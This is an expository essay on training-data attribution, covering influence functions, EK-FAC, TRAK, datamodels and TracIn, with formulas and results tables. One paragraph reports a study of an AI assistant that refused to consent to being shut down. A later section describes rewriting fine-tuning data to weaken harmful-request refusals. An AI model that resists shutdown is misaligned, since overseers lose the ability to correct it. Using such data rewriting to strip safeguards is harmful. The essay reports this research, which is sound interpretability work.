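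Koh and Liang had already added a damping constant, $\lambda$, to the Hessian. Damping is a numerical precaution, but it can also change the estimate substantially. In the example of the mean, a damping constant of 1 raises the Hessian from 1 to 2, which halves the estimate from $-1.5$ to $-0.75$.

Later researchers replaced the Hessian as well. A network's loss is a function of its outputs, and the outputs are a function of its parameters. The Hessian has one part that comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and another that comes from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the part from the loss:

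$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

Here $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Adding a damping term $\lambda I$ with any $\lambda > 0$ makes it invertible, so the formula used in practice replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$.

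The matrix is still far too large to write down. Koh and Liang avoided writing it down by using iterative solvers, which only need to multiply the Hessian by a vector. But a solver may take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and his colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal that training sends back from the output. Under the assumption that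 these vectors are statistically independent, the layer's curvature matrix factors into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals, which can be inverted separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have only a million entries each. EK-FAC takes the main directions of curvature from these matrices and then remeasures the curvature along each direction, which corrects part of the error from the independence assumption.

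Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the iterative solvers and orders of magnitude faster. Computing a gradient for every training document was still impractical, so they narrowed down the candidates, partly with a standard formula for matching words, and searched only a fraction of the data.

In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but had little to do with its subject. One was a passage on the government of Israel. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential document was a scene from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship has to leave its computer, Hal, behind. Another influential document was about a man close to death in a desert. The larger model seemed to generalize from the theme rather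 than the wording. Influence was also spread over many documents, which suggests that typical outputs aren't simply memorized. Surprisingly, a document's influence fell to nearly zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order to the query's.

Nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the novel to see whether its answer would change. The researchers analyzed only pretraining and only part of each layer, although the assistant that gave the answer had also been fine-tuned. They expected their estimates to miss abrupt changes in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

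### The proximal Bregman response

If influence estimates don't predict retraining, it would help to know what they do predict. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified a quantity that the repaired formula approximates much better, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters where training actually stopped. For the removal of example $z$, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimizes

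$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $f(\theta,x_i)$ is now the network's output on training input $x_i$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far an output has moved from its old value. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss for output $y$ on example $i$, then

$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

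For the squared loss $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ with target $t$, this equals $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, which doesn't depend on $t$. The sum therefore penalizes the network for changing its predictions, even wrong ones. The middle term pushes it to do worse on the removed example, and the last term keeps the parameters near where they were. Because $\theta^s$ minimizes the objective when nothing is removed, the definition makes sense for a network that hasn't finished training.

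In the example of the mean, with damping of 1, the PBRF gives a change of $-6/7$, about $-0.86$. The damped influence estimate of $-0.75$ is fairly close to this, but both are far from the true change of $-2$.

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, between retraining from scratch and continuing from the existing parameters;
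- the proximity gap, which comes from damping, since damping penalizes movement away from those parameters;
- the non-convergence gap, from the further training that an unfinished network undergoes when training resumes;
- the linearization error, from using a first-order approximation;
- the solver error, from computing the matrix inverse only approximately.

The three gaps are differences between the PBRF and retraining, while the two errors come from computing the PBRF inaccurately. On regression, image and language tasks, the gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy in neural networks, and for most networks the errors were at least ten times smaller. For a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

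The researchers also compared estimated changes in test loss with each kind of actual change on MNIST, removing a random training example each time. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
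| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining from scratch are indistinguishable from zero. They are lower than those Basu and colleagues found, partly because the examples removed here were random and usually have little effect, whereas Basu and colleagues removed the examples with the highest scores. The correlations with the PBRF are much higher, although the 0.52 for LeNet is still modest.

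Some of this success comes from the researchers writing the formula's own departures from retraining into the PBRF's definition. Agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, which helps anyone improving a solver, and Grosse and colleagues used it to check EK-FAC. But it can't show that the PBRF is what an investigator needs to know. Bae and colleagues argue that for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, people don't need to predict retraining exactly. That seems right for mislabelled examples, but someone who plans to delete documents and retrain the model needs to know what retraining will do.

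More damping reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. An engineer who raises the damping constant until the estimate agrees with the PBRF may be moving both further from the result of retraining.

### Random training and Bayesian influence

The starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and the effect of removing an example varies from run to run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) study how the distribution of trained models depends on the data. They derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training steps, without assuming a convex loss. On this view, a single retraining run is a poor test of an influence estimate, and a better test compares distributions over many runs.

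Bayesian influence functions, which also began with a derivation, avoid inverting the Hessian. In a 2026 paper, Kreer, Hoogland and colleagues sample many parameter settings near the trained ones and measure the covariance between the loss on a training example and the behaviour of interest. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, the samples spread out furthest in the shallow directions, in proportion to the inverse Hessian, so this covariance leads back to the classical formula. If it isn't, the samples can reflect features of the loss that second derivatives miss.

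### Removing groups of examples

Developers who filter data usually remove many examples at once. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates, and its error grows with the size of the group. Removing both 3 and 10 from the four numbers above changes the mean by $-2.5$, but the first-order estimates sum to only $-1.25$.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that a sum near zero can also hide large effects that cancel. They removed random groups containing 10 per cent of the MNIST training data and split each group into two clusters. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on several classes of digit. Restoring the missing curvature of the removed examples and rescaling the sum improved on the standard estimate, and giving each cluster's contribution its own weight improved it further. For a logistic regression with 30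 per cent of the data removed, the separate weights raised the median $R^2$, the share of variation that the estimates explain, from 0.891 to 0.945. For an image network with 1 per cent removed, they raised it from 0.965 to 0.975. But the researchers measured accuracy against the PBRF, so these figures don't show how well either method predicts retraining.

### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

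A more practical test is to change the influential examples and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this with four open language models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by influence on abstention, selected 2.5 per cent of the data from either end of the ranking, and fine-tuned the models again.

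When they deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, which are the interventions the formula is supposed to predict, the effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. But when they kept the questions and replaced the answers with refusals, the models abstained more often. Replacing the answers with attempts to answer had the opposite effect. Rewriting the influential examples worked much better than rewriting the same number of random ones, and better than rewriting examples chosen by several other methods, including TRAK, which comes from kernel theory.

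They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in one of the models. On HarmBench, a standard safety test, the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 when they rewrote the answers of the highest-ranked examples to discourage refusal, and to 0.631 when they rewrote random ones. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, however, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the selected ones (to 0.346 against 0.334, from a baseline of 0.792). When they rewrote answers to encourage refusal, the model also refused more harmless requests.

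The weak effect of deletion seems to conflict with *Concept Influence*, where removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced a bad trait. But the two studies used different behaviours and data, and a narrow trait that comes from a small set of bad examples may be easier to remove than a general habit that many examples support. The success of rewriting is harder to credit to the theory, because a new answer has a new gradient, and Luo and colleagues say that the influence formula doesn't predict the effect of the change. The formula was good at finding examples worth changing, but this was learned from their experiments rather than from the formula's derivation.

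### Were influence functions a cheap by-product?

Tuning explains only part of how influence functions developed. Researchers have changed almost every part of the calculation since 2017, but they took most of the changes from other mathematics. The Gauss-Newton matrix and EK-FAC came from work on faster optimizers, and both rest on derivations. The choices people make by hand are mostly the damping constant, the layers to include and the way to narrow down the candidate documents. The damping constant deserves the most suspicion. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) note in *Steering by Influence* that as it grows very large, the score reduces to plain gradient similarity, and the inverse Hessian no longer has any effect. Comparing the formula used in practice with gradient similarity therefore directly measures how much the curvature adds.

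Trial and error could plausibly have found the influence function formula, but this is unproven. A searcher could easily have thought of comparing gradients, because two examples with similar gradients push the model in the same direction. Multiplying by an inverse curvature matrix is less obvious, but some optimizers already do this to their gradients. The search needn't have taken very much compute either, because a searcher could have removed some examples, retrained, and used the same retrained models to score every candidate formula. But Jaeckel, Hampel and Cook all reached their results through mathematics, so their work is no evidence that trial and error would have led to the formula.

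The recognition premise is weakest here. Leave-one-out retraining is the obvious test that needs no theory, and on large networks it would have led a searcher to discard the formula. Researchers needed a theoretical analysis to separate errors in the calculation from differences between the PBRF and retraining. Recognition was still possible, since a searcher who tested formulas by rewriting examples might well have kept this one, but it would have depended on choosing that test, which researchers adopted only after they had the tool.

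There is also little reason to count the statisticians' original mathematics toward the cost of influence functions as a safety tool. The later theory should count, because Bae and colleagues worked out the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) specifically to explain influence functions. The engineering that took the method from 2,600 parameters to 52 billion should count too. But that is a modest amount of theory, and a trial-and-error search would have needed its own engineering to reach models of the same size.

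## TRAK: data attribution from kernel theory

Influence functions become unreliable in large networks partly because the loss of a real network isn't shaped like a bowl. *TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), dealt with this by approximating the trained network with a linear model. It then applied a formula from 1981 that estimates how removing one example changes a regression.

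The linear model comes from the theory of the neural tangent kernel. Let $f(z,\theta)$ be the network's output on example $z$. Near the trained parameters $\theta^*$,

$$f(z,\theta) \approx f(z,\theta^*) + g(z)^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The output may still depend on $z$ in a complicated way, but it is now linear in $\theta$. The network has become a regression in which each example's features are the entries of its own gradient, one per parameter. The dot product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel. In the limit of infinite width, training leaves these gradients practically unchanged, so the approximation holds from start to finish.

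Gradients in ordinary networks change a lot during training, so Park and colleagues computed them at the end, which gives the "after kernel." They relied on earlier experiments in which regression with such a kernel approximated a finite network fairly well. The idea of using a linear model came from theory, but the evidence that it works at ordinary widths is experimental.

### The algorithm

Park and colleagues compared versions of their method using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, so a perfect score is 1.

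The first step is to choose which output to linearize. They chose the log-odds of the correct answer,

$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If $p$ is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 and $f$ is about 2.2. The usual classification loss, $-\log p$, equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. A problem with 1,000 classes thus turns into a single question, correct or incorrect. This identity is exact. The decision to linearize the log-odds rather than the loss was partly empirical, because earlier work had found that the log-odds respond roughly additively to adding and removing training examples.

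TRAK then computes the gradient of $f$ for every training example. This step relies on the linear approximation, and it works better with the whole network. When Park and colleagues used only the last layer's features, the LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI, a task in which a language model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

A full gradient is as long as the list of parameters, so they multiplied each one by a random matrix to shorten it. For a language model with 300 million parameters, they reduced each gradient to 4,000 numbers. A theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss from 1984 guarantees that such projections approximately preserve dot products. The next step, however, inverts a matrix built from the shortened gradients, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that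 the theorem doesn't cover inversion. They prove that, without damping, the projected formula reproduces the original only if the projection has at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has independent directions. In a network with more parameters than examples, that is roughly the number of examples. With damping $\lambda$, the requirement falls to the order of the effective dimension,

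$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the curvatures in the different directions. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above $\lambda$ and hardly at all if it is far below.

Park and colleagues used no damping, and only 20,000 dimensions for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. That is too few by Hu and colleagues' standard, but matching the unprojected formula closely may not be the right goal. On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the LDS rose with the projection dimension up to a point and then fell. Park and colleagues suspect that a small projection acts as a regularizer, much as damping does. A theorem therefore supports part of the projection approximation, but researchers still have to tune the projection's size.

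The fourth step estimates the effect of leaving an example out. Without example $i$, the old optimum of the logistic regression is no longer a minimum, and a single step of Newton's method, which jumps to the bottom of the bowl that best fits the loss at the current point, gives the approximate new optimum. A standard identity for matrix inverses makes it unnecessary to invert a new matrix for each example. If $\phi$ is a projected gradient and $\Phi$ is the matrix of all of them for the training set, the output with the example minus the output without it is approximately

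$$\frac{\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $h_i$ is the leverage, which measures how much an example pulls the fit towards itself. In linear regression, dividing by $1-h_i$ makes the first-order influence formula exact. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, $1-h_i$ is the missing factor of 3/4.

Having derived this formula, Park and colleagues deleted two parts of it. The version they published is

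$$\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The last factor is the model's remaining uncertainty about the training example. It comes from the derivation, where it is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to $f$. An example that the model gets right with 99 per cent confidence receives a weight of 0.01, and one at 50 per cent receives 0.5.

These are their results on CIFAR-2 when they changed one or two parts at a time:

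| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK as published | 0.499 |
| With the leverage term restored | 0.499 |
| With $R$ restored | 0.403 |
| With both restored | 0.430 |
| Without the uncertainty weight | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |
| Averaging whole scores over models | 0.416 |

The derivation produced both the inverse matrix, which is indispensable, and $R$, which makes the score worse. Nobody would have known to drop $R$ until they had tested the score without it. Park and colleagues used CIFAR-2 as their main test bed while designing TRAK, so the table favours the choices they made.

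The fifth step is to average over several models, each trained on a random half of the data. The paper's reasons were that training is random and that averaging over subsets imitates the methods that measure influence by retraining. On CIFAR-2, TRAK scored 0.096 with one model and about 0.5 with 100. The researchers settled several details by trial. They averaged the uncertainty weights separately from the rest of the formula, mainly for numerical stability, and this raised the LDS from 0.416 to 0.499. Strictly, a model can only inform the scores of examples it was trained on, but updating every example's score worked slightly better.

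Another experiment by Park and colleagues counts against the kernel theory. At infinite width, every random starting point leads to the same kernel, so averaging the kernels of several networks and then computing the scores once should do no harm. On CIFAR-2 this gave an LDS of only 0.120. They concluded that the networks resemble a collection of different kernel models more than a single one.

Finally, they set small scores to zero, reasoning that a prediction usually depends on few training examples. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two binary classification tasks. For CIFAR-10, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest LDS.

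### Cost and accuracy in 2023

The main alternative was datamodels, which trains thousands of models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a regression that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. The times are in minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

| Task | TRAK models | TRAK minutes | TRAK LDS | Datamodels models | Datamodels minutes | Datamodels LDS |
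|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.1445 |

TRAK was between 125 and 275 times faster in these comparisons and scored higher, though datamodels could overtake it with more computing. In a separate test, TRAK with 100 models was about as good as datamodels with 50,000 at finding a small set of training images whose removal would make a retrained model misclassify a given picture.

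Influence functions scored only 0.037 on CIFAR-10, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues computed them from the last layer alone. Including more layers made the solver diverge or run out of memory. On QNLI, TRAK restricted to the last layer scored about the same as influence functions, so much of TRAK's advantage came from making it practical to use the full gradient.

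The figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), for example, treats the whole training procedure as a function of the weights on the training examples and estimates its derivatives. This accounts for the optimizer and learning-rate schedule, whereas TRAK uses only the final state of each model.

### Where the error comes from

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each approximation adds. They compared two extremes. In the first, the test example is identical to the training example, so removing the training example should matter a lot. In the second, the two are unrelated. The true influence is of order $B^2/n$ in the first case and $B/n$ in the second, ignoring logarithmic and similar factors, where $B$ is the length of the true parameter vector and $n$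 is the number of examples.

Linearization adds an error of the same order as the influence in both cases. An individual score can therefore be badly wrong, but influential examples still score about $B$ times higher than unrelated ones. The leave-one-out step, which dates from 1981, is the most accurate part of TRAK. Its error is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is negligible in a large dataset.

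Projection does the most damage. Reducing $d$ parameters to $k$ dimensions shrinks the scores of influential examples by a factor of $k/d$, but those of unrelated examples only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is 1 per cent of $d$, influential examples' scores shrink a hundredfold and unrelated examples' scores tenfold, so the gap between them narrows by a factor of ten. To preserve the gap, $k$ must be much larger than $d/B^2$.

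Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th-percentile score for identical pairs by the 95th-percentile score for unrelated pairs, so a ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence and 1.49 after linearization and the leave-one-out step. It fell to 1.11 after projection to half the dimensions, 0.89 after projection to a quarter, and 0.42 after projection to a tenth. On CIFAR-10, they tested whether the approximation could identify, for each of 100 test images, which of 100 training images would most raise the log-odds of the correct answer if removed. It identified the right one 75 times without projection and 26 times with projection to a quarter of the dimensions.

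The proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, a single minimum and a loss that curves upward in every direction. Large networks usually violate all of these. Tong and colleagues sketch, but don't fully prove, how a penalty on large parameters would extend the argument to networks with more parameters than examples, where they expect the same shrinkage. Their CIFAR-10 model was a logistic regression rather than a deep network, with 1,800 parameters and a test accuracy of 39 per cent.

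Taken literally, the result on projection would make TRAK useless for the 300-million-parameter language model, where Park and colleagues kept one dimension for every 75,000 parameters. Yet when they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, it got worse at the facts in question. This is probably because Tong and colleagues assume gradients spread about equally in all directions. Hu and colleagues report that the curvature in practice is concentrated in relatively few directions, in which case far fewer dimensions may be enough. Averaging whole scores over $M$ models can also help, since in Tong and colleagues' analysis it relaxes the condition on $k$ to one on $Mk$. TRAK instead averages the two factors separately, which leaves a bias that more models don't remove, although this version had the higher LDS.

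### Could someone have found TRAK without kernel theory?

Someone who knew influence functions could have derived TRAK without the neural tangent kernel. Park and colleagues note that their single-model score also follows from the influence formula if one replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. In 2016, two years before the neural tangent kernel was named, Mike Wojnowicz and colleagues used random projections to speed up influence estimates for regression models. Earlier work on Fisher kernels had also used gradients as features.

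It is less clear that someone with no derivation would have found TRAK. The natural starting point is to compare gradients directly, as TracIn does at several checkpoints. TracIn scored 0.056 on CIFAR-2, the same as TRAK without its inverse matrix. Multiplying by that matrix amounts to rescaling correlated features so that no direction dominates. This is routine in statistics, and a patient searcher might well have tried it. But the correction researchers had tried, dividing by the lengths of the gradients, made almost no difference. Trial and error could therefore plausibly have produced TRAK, though nobody has demonstrated it.

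Scoring the formulas in a trial-and-error search would at least have taken little computing. Park and colleagues evaluated each method against 500 retrained models, five for each of 100 subsets. The datamodels timings imply half a minute per model for CIFAR-10, so training all 500 would take about four hours. For ImageNet it would take about six days. The same models can then score any number of formulas. The test requires no kernel theory and would have picked out TRAK immediately, so the recognition premise holds much better here than it did for influence functions. It holds for the task that the LDS measures, predicting the effect of removing random halves of the data, but an investigator who wants to remove a few specific documents needs a further test.

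The tuning premise is about half right. Park and colleagues used experiments to find or adjust the averaging scheme, the projection size, the cut-off and the deletion of $R$. The tool barely works if either the averaging or the matrix derived from theory is removed.

The premise that the cost of kernel theory should count toward TRAK's cost is the hardest to defend. Theorists developed the neural tangent kernel to understand training and generalization, and the same formula can be derived from influence functions without it, so hardly any of the kernel's cost belongs to TRAK. That leaves the cost of adapting a regression formula from 1981, and a trial-and-error search would have had to be very cheap to beat that.

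## Data attribution without theory: retraining, text search and similarity

Leave-one-out retraining needs no formula, but training is random, so one comparison isn't enough. Estimating one example's effect on accuracy with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes about $1/\sigma^2$ runs, so covering $n$ examples takes about $n/\sigma^2$. For 50,000 examples and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, that is five million runs.

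Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the total number of training runs to about $1/\sigma^2$, whatever the size of the dataset. They trained each model on a random 70 per cent of the data. The influence of training example $i$ on a test example is then the share of models trained with $i$ that get the test example right, minus the share of models trained without $i$ that do. The same models can be used for every pair of examples. Their error bound is about 0.035 with 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and about 0.05 with 2,000 models for ImageNet. The method differs slightly from leave-one-out retraining because it measures an example's average effect on models trained on only 70 per cent of the data.

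They also tried training only the last layer on each subset, which took much less compute, but this failed completely to detect the examples the network had memorized.

Theory played a part in this case. Feldman had argued mathematically that a network has to memorize rare examples to reach the best accuracy on data with many rare types, and he and Zhang built the estimator to test that claim. But the estimator needs only elementary statistics, and someone who didn't know the theory could easily have thought of it.

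Data Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) starts from axioms about how to share credit fairly. It values an example by its average contribution when added to subsets of every size. The axioms determine what to measure, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that measuring it generally requires retraining repeatedly, which is infeasible even for models of moderate size. Feldman and Zhang describe their own measure as closely related to the Shapley value when the subsets contain half the data. Strictly, a plain average over all subsets is the related Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every subset rather than to every subset size, as the Shapley value does.

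### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the whole of training as a black box and fitted a simple function to it. Engineers have long done the same with expensive simulations, under the name of surrogate modelling. For one test image, the predicted output of a model trained on a subset $S'$ is

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

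The weight $\theta_i$ is the score of training example $i$. The researchers used linear regression to fit the weights to the difference between each retrained model's output for the right answer and its highest output for a wrong answer. They added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because they expected each prediction to depend on few examples.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. At 17 seconds per model on one A100 processor, this took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or about a week on a machine with eight A100s. Including other subset sizes and a second dataset of satellite images, they trained nearly four million models. Their predictions of average model outputs on new subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual averages. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made retrained models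 give a wrong answer.

*DsDm* (2024) explains that, with enough retrained models, the regression converges on the true weights of the best linear approximation. This requires at least thousands of models, which makes the method infeasible for a large language model.

Datamodels also led to a way to grade other attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues used for TRAK. Researchers predict each retrained model's output by adding up the method's scores for the examples in that model's training subset, then compare the ranking of these predictions with the ranking of the actual outputs. Suppose the summed scores for three subsets are 5, 2 and 1, and the retrained models' outputs are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The method ranks the first subset correctly but swaps the other two, so its LDS is 0.5. A real test uses many subsets and averages over many queries. The LDS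 doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, and it relies on effects adding up, which they don't always do.

### Gradient similarity during training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the loss on a test example through training. A gradient step on training example $z$ changes the loss on test example $z'$ by approximately

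$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

In a one-parameter model with a training gradient of 2, a test gradient of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step on $z$ lowers the test loss by about 0.6, and TracIn credits $z$ with that amount. If training used one example at a time, the credits would add up to roughly the whole fall in test loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this motivation as strong but the assumption of single-example training as unrealistic, because engineers train on batches. In practice people compute the dot products at a few saved checkpoints and add them up, and Barez and colleagues note that this may reduce accuracy. Some unusual examples have very large gradients, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that TracIn overestimates their influence.

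TracIn does have a derivation, but it is one line long. It takes no account of what later training does to the effect of an earlier step. SGD-influence, a method from 2019, does include this, by multiplying in the curvature at every later step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a large remaining error in such methods. Their formulas assume plain gradient descent, whereas engineers train most modern models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. The researchers derived a version for AdamW and compared both with actual retraining, in which they repeated a run but left one example out of one step. These are the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried:

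| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

For the two language models, a more faithful derivation roughly doubled the correlation. Both methods still do poorly at high learning rates, where each step is large and the first-order errors build up.

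MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, also follows the training run instead of relying only on the final parameters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) say that such methods could match leave-one-out retraining more closely, but they left MAGIC out of their comparison because it doesn't scale well to many queries.

### Matching words and representations

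BM25 ignores the model altogether. Stephen Robertson and his colleagues published it in 1994 for searching document collections. The score of document $d$ for a query is

$$\sum_{w} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{d}\right)}$$

where the sum runs over the words of the query, $f_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the document, and $|d|/\bar d$ is the document's length relative to the average. $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is large for rare words. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents lose points. People tune the constants $k$ and $b$. BM25 owes something to a probabilistic theory of document retrieval, but it owes nothing to deep learning theory.

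Other methods compare a model's internal activity on a training example with its activity on the query. The simplest, RepSim, measures the similarity between the final layer's activity at the last token of each. Li and colleagues' method, RepT, joins the activity at the end of the prompt to the gradient at the first token of the response. The gradient indicates how the activity would have to change to produce that response. They give reasons for this choice but no derivation, and they pick the layer by measuring where the activity changes most from one layer to the next.

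The methods need very different amounts of compute. In the table, $m$ is the number of retrained models and $c$ is the number of checkpoints. The last column is for a single query, so $q$ queries need $q$ times that amount.

| Method | Work done once for $n$ examples | Work for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | about $n/\sigma^2$ training runs | a prediction from every model |
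| Subset retraining, datamodels | $m$ training runs, usually thousands | $m$ predictions, plus a regression for datamodels |
| TracIn | $cn$ gradients | $c$ gradients, $cn$ dot products |
| Representation matching | $n$ passes through the model | one pass, $n$ dot products |
| BM25 | indexing the text | one look-up |
| Influence functions | $n$ gradients and a curvature estimate | one gradient, one inverse-curvature product, $n$ dot products |

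Reusing gradients for later queries also requires storing them. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 gigabytes, so a million examples would fill 16 petabytes. The paper's compression method reduced each gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, at a quarter of a second per example on one processor. A million examples would then take about three days and 116 gigabytes. That is feasible, but BM25 could index the same documents on a laptop.

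### Where the standards of success came from

The recognition premise requires that researchers could recognise a good attribution method without deep learning theory, and they mostly could. Cook proposed deleting a case and refitting the model for regression in 1977. The LDS applies the ordinary practice of testing a fitted model on fresh samples, with subsets of the training data as the samples. In counterfactual retraining, researchers remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and measure how much the behaviour changes. In other tests, they plant documents in the training data and check whether the method finds them. A searcher could have set up any of these tests without a theory of neural networks.

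Retraining was impractical for models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, so Heo and colleagues used a derived formula as the standard. They graded each compression method by how well its rankings agreed with those of uncompressed EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and his colleagues used for influence functions. On GPT-2, they had found that two measures of agreement with EK-FAC had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.95 with LDS, so the standard still rests indirectly on retraining. It would be a bad way to grade a method from outside the influence-function family, however, because a method that predicted retraining better than EK-FAC would be graded down for disagreeing with it.

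The standards can also rank tools differently, so a searcher who relies on one may choose a tool that does badly on another. The clearest example comes from a test with planted facts.

### A test with planted facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested attribution methods by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts that it could have learned only from the planted documents. One task used functions with new names, each of which always returns the same value, and the other used arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The researchers then asked the model about a fact in a format it had never seen in training, and measured each method's recall, the share of the fact's $N$ supporting documents that the method placed among its top $N$.

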